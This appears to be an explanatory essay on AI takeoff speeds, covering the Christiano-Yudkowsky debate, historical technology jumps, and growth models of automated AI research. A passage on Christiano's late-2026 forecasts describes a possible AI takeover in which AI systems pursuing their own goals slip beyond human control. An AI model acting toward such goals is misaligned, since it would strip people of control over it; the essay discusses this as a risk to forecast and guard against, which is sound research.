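*Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) proposes an alternative to world output as a measure, which is the speed of progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. Cotra imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, the fields would then make in each calendar year. This measure depends less on regulators and customers, because a laboratory can make a better battery before anyone is allowed to sell it. It would still miss a takeoff that happened mostly inside AI companies' own software.

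### Aeroplanes, bombs and AlphaGo

Yudkowsky also disputed Christiano's reading of history. He thought nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and AlphaGo (the Google DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016) had all arrived abruptly. A slightly worse Wright Flyer would have stayed on the ground, and earlier gliders had not earned a tenth of what airlines later did.

Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been, and asked him whether he would expect the arrival of neural networks to show up as a noticeable jump in a graph of chess programs' strength over time. Christiano generally expects jumps when little effort has gone into a problem and somebody suddenly puts in a lot. Few people had worked on Go programs before DeepMind put a large team and a lot of computing power into one. AI as a whole is now in the opposite position, because companies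 are already spending as much on it as they can raise.

The history of the aeroplane supports both of them. Powered flight began at a definite moment in 1903, but the first machines could carry almost nothing, and aviation took decades to matter to the economy. A new ability can appear suddenly and still take years to become useful. This supports Christiano's view for technologies that have to wait for factories and airports, but less so for software, which a company can copy onto all of its computers in a day.

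Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet that would separate their views, but they agreed to record forecasts on one question. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. Since Yudkowsky's figure was only about twice Christiano's, the result is mild evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. Scores had also been improving steadily for several years, so the result is better evidence about how fast AI progresses than about whether it progresses in jumps.

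### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts tried to count discontinuities in historical trends rather than argue from individual examples. Its researchers collected just under forty trends, including the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the brightness of artificial light. They called a discontinuity large if it was equal to more than a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if it did not depend on a doubtful reading of the earlier trend.

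AI Impacts found ten events that caused a large and robust discontinuity in at least one technological trend, and about fifty smaller or less certain ones. The ten include the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the George Washington Bridge, whose main span was nearly twice as long as the previous record. About a third of the trends had at least one large jump. On average, each trend had roughly one large jump per thousand years over the period covered.

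A third is too high as a base rate for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for trends that people suspected of containing jumps. One jump per thousand years is probably too low for AI, because many of the trends go back to times when almost nothing changed from one century to the next, whereas AI researchers now try more new ideas in a year than shipbuilders once tried in several generations. Even so, the two figures show that large jumps are uncommon, but not so rare that we can dismiss the possibility of one in AI.

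Some of the ten events fit Christiano's explanation well, because nobody had been trying to improve the quantity that jumped. In the First World War, Germany built the Paris Gun to shell a city 120 kilometres away. Its shells also went higher than any earlier man-made object, but artillery officers had no reason to care about height. Nuclear weapons released far more energy for their weight than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar, because the first bombs were so expensive.

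Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, don't fit well with the argument that progress is gradual when many people are searching for an improvement. Physicists had been searching hard since 1911 for ones that worked at higher temperatures. They had reached 23 degrees above absolute zero by 1973 and about 35 in 1986. In 1987 a newly discovered ceramic worked at 93, a bigger gain than the field had made in the previous 75 years. The effect on the world was much more gradual, since the ceramic was brittle and difficult to make into wire. An equally large discovery in AI software might not face such an obstacle.

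### Christiano's forecast in November 2026

By late 2026 Christiano was arguing that AI might soon become uncontrollable. He runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on making AI do what people intend, and had recently joined OpenAI's board. In November he gave three public lectures in Toronto at the invitation of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

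He gave shorter-term estimates the following week in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He saw about a one-in-three chance that the current path would lead to superintelligence within a year, meaning AI so much better than people at almost everything that people would have very little chance of controlling it. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if companies took no precautions that slowed them down.

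*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Christiano's main short-term worry, which is that companies are automating AI development and that this will rapidly increase both the amount and the quality of the labour that goes into it. This process would still be continuous, and it would not need a secret breakthrough or a single brilliant machine. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, remarks that Christiano could have described almost the same world in 2016, apart from the dates.

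Forecast dates have changed a great deal. In the comment about the doubling test, Christiano had thought the 2030s were the most likely decade for AI that transforms the world. Many other forecasters also shortened their estimates in November, after a report on AI research by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, though not all went as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz calls superintelligence in 2027 a realistic possibility but worries that some people now treat it as the expected outcome.

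Christiano's new forecast is also hard to reconcile with his old test. If superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027, world output will not have doubled over any four-year period, because growth is still close to its usual rate, so by his own definition the takeoff would almost certainly be fast. *Takeoff speeds* (2018) describes weaker AI bringing growth of 50% a year before the strongest systems exist, and that would never have happened. His reasoning about slightly worse versions could still be right. There have been many of them, each somewhat better than the last, but they have followed one another too quickly for the rest of the economy to absorb them. The other two thirds of his forecast leave more time, so the takeoff could still be slow by his test.

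He wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and the companies would then feel unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. He also thinks no single current method has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

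A gradual takeoff would give people experience with weaker AI systems before they had to deal with stronger ones. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that a slow takeoff is probably safer, but not clearly so, because very capable AI would already have disrupted the economy and society before the greatest danger arrived. A continuous takeoff that takes only a year or two offers much less of this experience. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *Davidson on takeoff speeds* discusses a model in which AI goes from doing a fifth of all jobs to doing all of them in about three years. He compares a fast but continuous takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but which nobody would want to ski down.

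The delay before people can respond matters as much as the size of each step. In the accelerating example from the first section, the first doubling of capability takes a year and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before. Suppose a company decides after the second doubling that its security is too weak, and begins a two-year programme to fix it. Capability doubles seven more times before the programme is finished, so the models it has to protect are then 128 times as capable as the ones it was designed for.

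## How research labour can multiply without a break in the trend

Capability can grow a hundredfold in two years without a sudden jump, because extra research labour speeds up progress that still takes time to accumulate. A company that puts ten times as many researchers to work will have the same models at the end of the first day, but within months its models will be much better than they would otherwise have been. How much better depends on how quickly the researchers use up the easy ideas.

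### A tenfold increase in effort

In the growth equation from the first section, dA/dt = A^(1−b) × E^l, A is software efficiency and E is research effort. If l and b are both 1, the equation becomes dA/dt = E. If A starts at 1 and effort stays at 1 per year, A is 2 after a year. If the company instead raises effort to 10 on the first day and keeps it there, A is 11.

| Time since the increase | A with effort 1 | A with effort 10 | Growth rate of A with effort 10 (per year) |
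|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| One day | 1.003 | 1.03 | 9.7 |
| One week | 1.02 | 1.19 | 8.4 |
| One month | 1.08 | 1.83 | 5.5 |
| Six months | 1.5 | 6 | 1.7 |
| One year | 2 | 11 | 0.91 |

The growth rate is the speed at which A rises, divided by A. It starts at ten times the old rate of 1 and falls below the old rate by the end of the year, because each new unit of efficiency takes as much work as the last but is a smaller percentage gain. The first doubling takes five weeks, the second ten, and the third twenty-one. To hold the growth rate at 10, the company would have to raise effort in proportion to A. By the end of the year, A would be about 22,000 and effort about 220,000. No company could hire people that quickly for long, but AI might supply the labour if better software let the same chips run more AI researchers.

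The curve bends sharply on the first day but never jumps. Someone who checked only at the start and end of the year would seem to see nine extra years of progress arrive at once, because A would have needed ten years to reach 11 with the old effort. Customers are in roughly this position, since companies release models at intervals and keep some of the stronger ones to themselves.

If l is 0.5, producing the same curve requires a hundredfold increase in labour. If l is 1, a hundredfold increase raises A to 101 within a year, with the first doubling in less than four days. This growth is still continuous, but few people outside the company could distinguish it from a jump.

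The value of b matters even more. If b were 0, ideas would never get harder to find, and the tenfold effort would multiply A by about 22,000 in a year, while the old effort would multiply it by about 2.7. But the equation rules out jumps for any values of b and l, so fields where research labour has multiplied provide better evidence.

### Eighteen times the effort for the same pace

The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades after the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that the doubling had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing the research spending of chip firms and equipment makers by the wage of a skilled worker. In a 2017 draft of the paper, they tried stricter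 and looser rules for which firms' spending to include, and the increase ranged from eightfold to 26-fold. They assumed that transistor density grew at a steady 35% a year throughout.

Research labour thus multiplied for over forty years without speeding up progress, because all of the increase went into keeping the pace from falling. Some of the new labour in AI research will probably also be needed just to maintain the pace, since progress so far has relied on a human workforce that was itself growing two- or threefold a year. Chan and colleagues suggest imagining the reverse. If there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast, AI progress would probably slow dramatically.

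Chips are an imperfect precedent because research effort grew by only about 7% a year, whereas AI labour could grow by that much in a few weeks. Nobody knows how fast chips would have improved if the industry had had eighteen times as many researchers in 1971.

Other fields needed much more effort for much less progress. Research to improve corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, and soybean research rose by about the same factor, while the yields of major American crops grew by around 1.5% a year. The increase for corn was only about fivefold if research on pests and weeds is included. The 2017 draft also estimated that effort on new drugs rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014, and that by 2014 each unit of effort produced a fifth as many new drugs as in 1970. Across the American economy, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s while productivity growth slowed somewhat.

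On a rough comparison of these figures, chip density doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, while corn yields doubled about once as effort on seeds doubled four and a half times. Ideas got harder to find in both fields, but extra labour achieved far more in chips. Ideas get harder to find in AI too, but unless we know how much harder, we can infer little about what a much larger workforce could achieve there.

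Some economists dispute what the chip figures mean. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an early version of the paper by Bloom and colleagues, notes that after 25 doublings a chip is about 32 million times as dense as at the start. The next doubling adds another 32 million times the original density, so it would not be surprising if it took 25 times as many researchers as the first. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, likewise say they would have objected much less to a paper about whether exponential growth was getting harder to achieve. Bloom and colleagues had conceded that this would be a more accurate title.

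The objection is fair but makes little difference for AI research, where the percentage gain is what matters. Doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, however efficient the software already was.

### Twenty million researchers

A company can add AI labour by running more copies of a model, which is much quicker than training graduates. Chan and colleagues estimate how large this workforce could be by counting *tokens*, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. The compute OpenAI has for running models can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a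 tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people the leading companies employ.

The calculation assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would cost about as much to run as current models, but it could cost far more. If a day of expert work took a hundred times as much compute, the twenty million would shrink to 200,000, which is still far more than the human research staff of any AI company. The estimate also counts all the compute OpenAI uses to run models, including what now serves its customers, so OpenAI would have to stop selling its product to put the whole AI workforce on research.

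The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which in October 2025 gave a central estimate of 7 million workers and a range of 400,000 to 300 million. Much of the uncertainty is about how much computation it takes to match a day of human work. A person thinking at 380 words a minute uses about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, and at that rate OpenAI's models could match 80 million people. However, on software tasks that take people about an hour, the models needed between 100,000 and a million tokens, which implies 2.4 to 24 million workers. Dividing OpenAI's compute by a common estimate of the human brain's computing power gives only about 100,000 workers. The highest of these estimates is 800 times the lowest.

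The potential workforce is growing quickly, whatever its starting size. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that two years' worth of new chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the best current models, or billions using cheaper ones. According to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. At that rate, a workforce would grow about a hundredfold in three years.

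Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If this continued, a company could get a hundred times as much work for the same money in under two years. Part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware, so a company with a fixed stock of chips would have to wait longer for the same increase.

### Why the labour arrives task by task

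AI takes over some research tasks years before others. It would suddenly add twenty million researchers only if one model could do none of the job and the next could do all of it. Suppose a project needs many different tasks and AI can do a fifth of them in almost no time. People can then spend all their time on the other four fifths and finish 1.25 times as much work. If AI can do half the tasks, they finish twice as much, and if it can do 90%, ten times as much.

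The increase is therefore slow at first and very steep near the end. Automating the first 90% of tasks multiplies output tenfold, and going from 90% to 99% multiplies it tenfold again. If AI research went from 90% to 99% in a week, the labour supply would jump even though AI had been taking over tasks one at a time. Capability would still start from its old level but would begin to rise much faster.

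Counting workers can hide this process. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises a simple headcount model for implying that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper distinguishes between the share of research tasks that AI can do and how much work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. More chips can add millions of AI workers, but no number of them can complete a task that AI cannot do.

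Tom Davidson built the most detailed early model of this transition in 2023 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In this "compute-centric" model, AI's ability depends on the *effective compute* used in training, which is the physical amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all intellectual work would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of it, measured by economic value. Between those two points, AI takes over more tasks as effective compute grows. Some of those tasks are in AI research, so progress speeds up before AI can do everything.

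Davidson guessed that by the time AI could do 20% of all intellectual work, it would be speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. In the simulations, AI's growing help cut the remaining time to full automation by a factor of about 2.5.

The 10,000-fold gap was only a guess, and Astral Codex Ten describes a range from tenfold to a billionfold. One reason to expect a small gap is that a human brain has only about three times as many connections as a chimpanzee's, and tripling the connections in a language model would take about ten times as much training compute. A reason to expect a large gap is that machines may have taken over more than 80% of the work people did in 1700, most of it farm work, using methods that left them far from able to do the rest.

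Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of intellectual work to AI that could do all of it, giving a 10% chance of less than three months, 25% of less than a year, 50% of less than three years and 80% of less than ten. These estimates are about what AI would be able to do, and employers might take much longer to adopt it. For AI research alone, the period starts earlier, since AI would probably be able to do 20% of that work sooner. Davidson gave a 10% chance that this period would last less than a year, 30% less than three years and 70% less than ten.

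Davidson expected progress to be even faster after full automation, although new ideas would by then be much harder to find. If 20,000 researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, each doubling takes 40,000 years of one person's work. By the time AI can do everything, a doubling may take a hundred times as much, or 4 million years of work. But a company might by then be able to run 100 million AI researchers. Dividing the work among them gives about two weeks for the next doubling, though Davidson estimated about a month. The 5,000-fold rise in labour far outweighs the hundredfold rise in difficulty, provided that so many researchers can usefully work at once.

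The model's dates now look much too late. Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson expected investors to "wake up" to AI around 2034, AI to do much of the research around 2040, and human-level AI in 2043. By 2026, AI companies were spending more, relative to the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Chan and colleagues also report that AI finished 26% of research and development work at Anthropic with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

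If powerful AI arrives earlier than Davidson predicted, that is a reason to expect a shorter takeoff too, because it probably means that powerful AI needs less training compute than Davidson assumed. Davidson could still be right about the takeoff's length despite being wrong about the dates. When the compute requirement is 100,000 times lower, the model's estimate of the chance that AI goes from 20% to 100% of intellectual work within one year rises from 25% to 40%. The chance that this happens within three years rises from 50% to 70%.

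Anthropic's 26% is one company's measure of its own work, and it may not correspond to 20% in Davidson's sense. If it roughly does, his original odds for AI research give a 30% chance that full automation comes by about 2029 and a 30% chance that it comes after 2036. Chan and colleagues are more optimistic. The length of the tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, and if this continues, AI will be able to do research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. In October 2026 Epoch AI concluded that AI could not yet automate AI research.

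The ability to do longer tasks is also not quite what the forecast needs to measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an AI can get better at tasks in general without getting better at the particular research activities that hold development back. Davidson's model ignores this difficulty because it ranks every task on a single scale of effective compute. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a later model of automation and economic growth, also starts from compute, but it calculates how much people would choose to invest instead of fixing a date when investors recognise AI's potential.

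### Medicine, energy and chips

Automated researchers could also work on subjects other than AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human research labour could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. They think that even if AI improved at half its recent rate, its research effort could overtake that of all human researchers and then grow another millionfold within a decade. A millionfold in ten years is about fourfold a year, slightly less than the growth Li measured in the capacity to run agents. But the growth Li measured depended on buying many more chips each year, which companies could not continue for a decade without a vast expansion of chip production.

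Even a century of progress in ten years would be only a tenfold speed-up. That is far less than a millionfold increase in labour, so the extra labour could produce it even if ideas became much harder to find and physical work caused delays.

A battery laboratory that gains ten thousand AI researchers will develop better batteries, but these will do almost nothing to improve the researchers. As in the tenfold example, the laboratory's growth rate would rise sharply and then fall back as the easy ideas ran out, unless AI companies kept supplying more labour. AI software research is different because its product is the labour itself, so a discovery can make the whole workforce more productive the next day.

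Chips and power stations are somewhere in between. Better chips and cheaper electricity would let companies run more AI researchers, who could then design better chips and power stations. Cunningham and colleagues note that arguably most technologies have some feedback effect like this. But each round of hardware improvement usually takes years, because someone has to build or refit a factory. In Yudkowsky's comparison with the Chicago reactor, these slower improvements would correspond to the delayed neutrons.

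The returns to extra labour would also vary widely by field. If the historical relationship between seed research and corn yields held, a hundredfold increase in cumulative seed research would raise yields to between two and three times their present level. The same increase in chip research would imply more than thirty further doublings of transistor density, which physical limits would almost certainly prevent.

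In medicine, testing is the slow part. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* notes that any drug approved through clinical trials by 2030 is already in development, so a molecule that an AI designed this year would be unlikely to reach patients by then under current rules. Epoch AI expects physical research to have advanced proportionally less than digital research by 2030. Robots could eventually do more of the laboratory work, but Denain and Rivière, in *How fast could robot production scale up?*, point out that factories have to build each robot from parts, whereas a company can copy software almost instantly. Even a sudden improvement in robots' abilities would therefore take years to spread through laboratories.

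Spreading AI labour across many fields would slow AI progress. If a company moved half of its AI researchers to medicine, its software progress would slow by half if l is 1, or by about 30% if l is 0.5. A company that wanted cures as soon as possible might still have all its AI researchers work on AI first, since better AI would later supply more and better medical researchers.

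## The case for a runaway acceleration without a jump

If AI could do all of AI research, better software would give a company more and better researchers, who would improve the software again. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in March 2025 that this loop could keep accelerating without new chips. Chan and colleagues, who include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, made a similar case in September 2026, though they call the evidence preliminary. On this view, each improvement could be about as big as the ones researchers make today, but improvements would come faster and faster until years of progress fitted into months.

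Chan and colleagues expect AI companies to automate their own research before most other kinds of work. This research happens almost entirely on computers, often has a clear measure of success, and is the work the companies know best. The first company to automate it also gains an advantage over its competitors.

### When the loop speeds up

The growth equation from the first section, dA/dt = A^(1−b) × E^l, shows what the loop needs in order to accelerate. A is software efficiency and E is research effort. Under full automation, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA, where k is a constant that depends on how many chips the company has. Putting this into the equation gives

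dA/dt = A^(1−b) × (kA)^l = k^l × A^(1+l−b)

and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(1/A) × dA/dt = k^l × A^(l−b)

Since k^l stays the same, an increase in A raises the growth rate if l is greater than b and lowers it if l is smaller. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^l, but it also uses up some of the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^b.

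Researchers usually express this condition as a ratio, r = l/b, which they call the *returns to research effort*. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the work ever done on the problem. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, count a year's work by 200 people as twice the effort of a year's work by 100.

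Suppose r is 1. Each doubling of cumulative effort then doubles software efficiency and the number of AI researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but twice as many researchers are doing it, so it takes just as long and efficiency keeps growing at a steady percentage rate.

If r is 2, the workforce quadruples while the work required only doubles, so the next doubling of effort takes half as long. If r is 0.5, the workforce grows by only 41%, so the next doubling takes 41% longer. When r is below 1, AI still improves AI, but each round helps less than the one before.

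The assumption that E is proportional to A is safest for improvements that make an existing model cheaper to run, since the company can run more copies. It is less certain for improvements that make a model more capable. Chan and colleagues assume that a model trained twice as efficiently is worth twice as many researchers, and acknowledge that this is questionable.

### Seventeen months or nine years

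Chan and colleagues work through an example in which software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months, a recent estimate of its current pace. They set l to 1.40 and b to 1.01, the averages of estimates for three fields of AI, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long.

Suppose instead that l is 0.7 and b is 1, so r is 0.7. The first doubling again takes 4.5 months, but each later one takes about 1.23 (2^0.3) times as long as the one before.

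| Doubling of software efficiency | Length in months, r = 1.4 | Total months, r = 1.4 | Length in months, r = 0.7 | Total months, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.4 | 7.9 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| Third | 2.6 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 16.9 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 14.1 | 10.3 | 35.6 |
| Seventh | 0.9 | 16.1 | 15.7 | 64.0 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 17.3 | 23.8 | 107 |

When AI does all the research, making the software 512 times as efficient takes about 17 months if r is 1.4 and almost nine years if r is 0.7. Full automation is therefore compatible with a gradual takeoff.

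In the accelerating case, progress speeds up gradually at first. But the last twelve of the 17 months contain nearly eight doublings, which would have taken about three years at the old pace. By the end, software is improving more than ten times as fast as at the start, so progress that would once have taken a year takes about five weeks.

Both cases start at the pace that human researchers had already reached, which assumes that replacing thousands of people with millions of AI researchers makes no immediate difference. Davidson and colleagues treat any initial speed-up separately from whether progress accelerates afterwards. The initial speed-up can matter more than r. If full automation immediately made software progress ten times faster, the nine doublings with an r of 0.7 would take less than eleven months, so takeoff would be fast even though progress was slowing down the whole time.

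### How researchers estimate r

Chan and colleagues' example uses estimates from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Ho and Whitfill studied computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They counted each year's papers in OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic work, as a proxy for research effort in each field. They then compared the growth in that count with an existing estimate of how quickly the field's software improved, and used Bayesian statistics to work out which values of r were most plausible.

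The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include 1, so progress in those fields could either accelerate or fade.

The separate values of l and b are much less reliable than their ratio. An l of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, although researchers would be expected to duplicate some of one another's work. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic. They had only one average rate of software progress for each field, which is too little data to determine two exponents, but they hope it is enough to estimate r.

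The exponents still matter for timing. If l and b were both half as large as in Chan and colleagues' example, r would still be 1.4, but each doubling would take 87% as long as the one before instead of 76%. Nine doublings would take 25 months instead of 17.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r without counting papers. They estimated that since late 2022 OpenAI's staff had grown about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold. They gave compute two thirds of the weight, because it accounts for roughly that share of research spending, and found that research effort grew a little more than threefold a year. They assumed that software efficiency had grown threefold a year. These figures imply an r just below 1.

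This result depends heavily on the rate of software progress. A doubling every 4.5 months, the pace in Chan and colleagues' example, is more than sixfold growth a year. With the same growth in staff and compute, that pace would make r about 1.6. Epoch AI's 80% range for algorithmic progress, from twofold to fiftyfold a year, would put r between 0.6 and 3.4.

Even a precise measurement of past progress might overstate r, because some gains, such as those from the transformer, depended partly on companies buying many more chips at the same time. These estimates of r also don't account for a shortage of computing power for experiments. Ho and Whitfill's rough correction for that shortage would cut the estimates to a third of their value.

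Other omissions probably make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates cover only a model's initial training. They leave out gains from better tools and from *post-training*, the further training that turns a model into a useful assistant or agent. They also count a more capable model only as a larger number of researchers, which may undervalue improvements in ability. The calculation for OpenAI also leaves out academic researchers, although the company uses their ideas. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would lower the estimated growth in research effort and raise r.

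Davidson and colleagues compare AI with other kinds of software. They cite estimates that r is about 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan within given limits) and 3.5 for problem-solving programs. For AI software, they report Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Eth and Davidson considered 0.5 to 2 reasonable after allowing for scarce computing power.

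Because r could easily be above or below 1, Davidson and colleagues give about a 50% chance that the software loop alone would sustain acceleration if people do not deliberately slow it down. This seems about right for the evidence they had. They are more confident about slower loops, giving 65% for AI that designs better chips and 80% for AI and robots that build more of them. The r values of loops that run together add up, so a software loop whose r is slightly below 1 could still contribute to a broader acceleration, at a pace that depends partly on how quickly factories can expand.

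In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) roughly guessed that there was about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. They counted years of total progress at recent rates, including the part that came from buying more chips, but assumed that better software would have to produce all of it during the explosion. Three years by this measure therefore requires more software progress than the three years in the example above.

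### Why progress would not become infinite

Taken literally, the accelerating case reaches infinity after 19 months. Each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take a finite time, just as a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to one. The twentieth doubling would take less than a day.

Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford could not make infinite progress in five minutes. They would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Economists developed the growth equation for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, and nobody has tested it on a workforce that multiplies a thousandfold within a year or two.

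Ord's more general reason is that every improvement must go through a loop before it can help with the next one. Someone has to have an idea, test it, build it into a model and put that model to work. If the loop takes at least a week, it can happen only 52 times in a year, and 52 finite improvements cannot add up to an infinite one. Ord compares this with the howl of a microphone placed too close to its loudspeaker. If they were 30 metres apart, the sound would get louder in steps, each lasting about a tenth of a second.

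A minimum loop time does not rule out very fast growth, because each round could bring a larger gain than the last. If AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third, and so on, it would eventually outpace growth at any fixed percentage rate but remain finite on every date. Ord thinks this kind of growth is more likely than growth towards infinity on a particular date.

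Ord also describes how such an acceleration might end. At first, AI capability grows at the pace of human research. Automation then shortens the loop, so growth speeds up. Once the loop cannot get much shorter, growth settles at a constant, very high percentage rate. Finally, growth slows and levels off as AI approaches the limits of its hardware, training data or basic design.

World population growth accelerated in a similar way, as Davidson and colleagues note. By their rough figures, doubling from 200 million to 400 million took 1,100 years, but doubling from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion took only 40. More people had more ideas about how to grow food, which allowed still more people to live. This acceleration lasted a long time, but population growth has since slowed.

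For AI, the important question is how much it would improve before r fell below 1. If this happened after nine doublings, software would be 512 times as efficient as at the start, and after twenty, about a million times. Neither the growth equation nor the data used to estimate r can show where the limit is.

### Persistent search in mathematics and AI research

The loop cannot run on its own until AI can do all of the research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects this within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its progress in mathematics.

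By Patel's account, AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In autumn 2026, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions that each carried a million-dollar prize. Patel attributes such results to AI's extraordinary persistence and its ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. He quotes an objection from Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up important new areas of mathematics.

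Patel answers that AI research depends less on these abilities. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a new concept can be worth more to them than a long list of solved problems. AI companies mainly want to know which changes make training cheaper or models smarter, and they have made fifteen years of progress without much new theory. Testing thousands of unremarkable ideas has limited value in mathematics, but an AI company could make a lot of money from the few that improved its models.

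Patel gives the transformer as an example. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years before they did. Before 2017, many researchers had recognised that *attention*, a way for a network to pick out the relevant parts of a text, could make training easier to spread over many chips. On this account, a tireless researcher who had read everything could have combined the existing ideas sooner.

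This is easy to say about the transformer in hindsight. In 2015 there were many other combinations to try, and most of them would have failed. Testing an idea also costs more in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof cheaply, but a company has to train a new network design, sometimes at large scale, to find out whether it works. AI may be able to reduce this cost by choosing better experiments. Chan and colleagues note that, in some situations, AI has predicted more accurately than human experts which research ideas would succeed.

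Patel's argument is a good reason to expect automation to arrive soon, but it gives little evidence about r. Persistent search might find a large stock of ideas that people overlooked, then slow down once it used them up. Progress would then resemble the case with an r of 0.7, perhaps after a large initial speed-up. For AI progress to keep accelerating, the search would have to keep finding enough new ideas as the easy ones ran out.

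### What people outside the companies would see

A foom and a runaway acceleration could both leave one company with overwhelmingly powerful AI, but a runaway acceleration does not depend on a discovery that rivals lack. Several companies could progress along much the same curve at once, and each could see its progress speeding up.

A small lead would become more valuable over time. Suppose two companies follow the accelerating case, one three months behind the other. Three months after the leader starts, its software is about 1.6 times as efficient as its rival's. After 18 months it is about 35 times as efficient, although the rival is still only three months behind. The leader might then be able to dominate the rival without having made a sudden jump.

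Companies could also accelerate together when none of them could do so alone. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) calculates how much further improvement each improvement leads to, after allowing for the growing difficulty of research. This number works like k in Fermi's reactor, so gains build on one another only if it is above 1. Suppose an improvement at one company leads to 0.6 of a further improvement there and 0.5 at a rival that learns from it. If the rival's improvements have the same effects, the total is 1.1 and gains can build on one another across the industry, whereas each company in isolation would have only 0.6.

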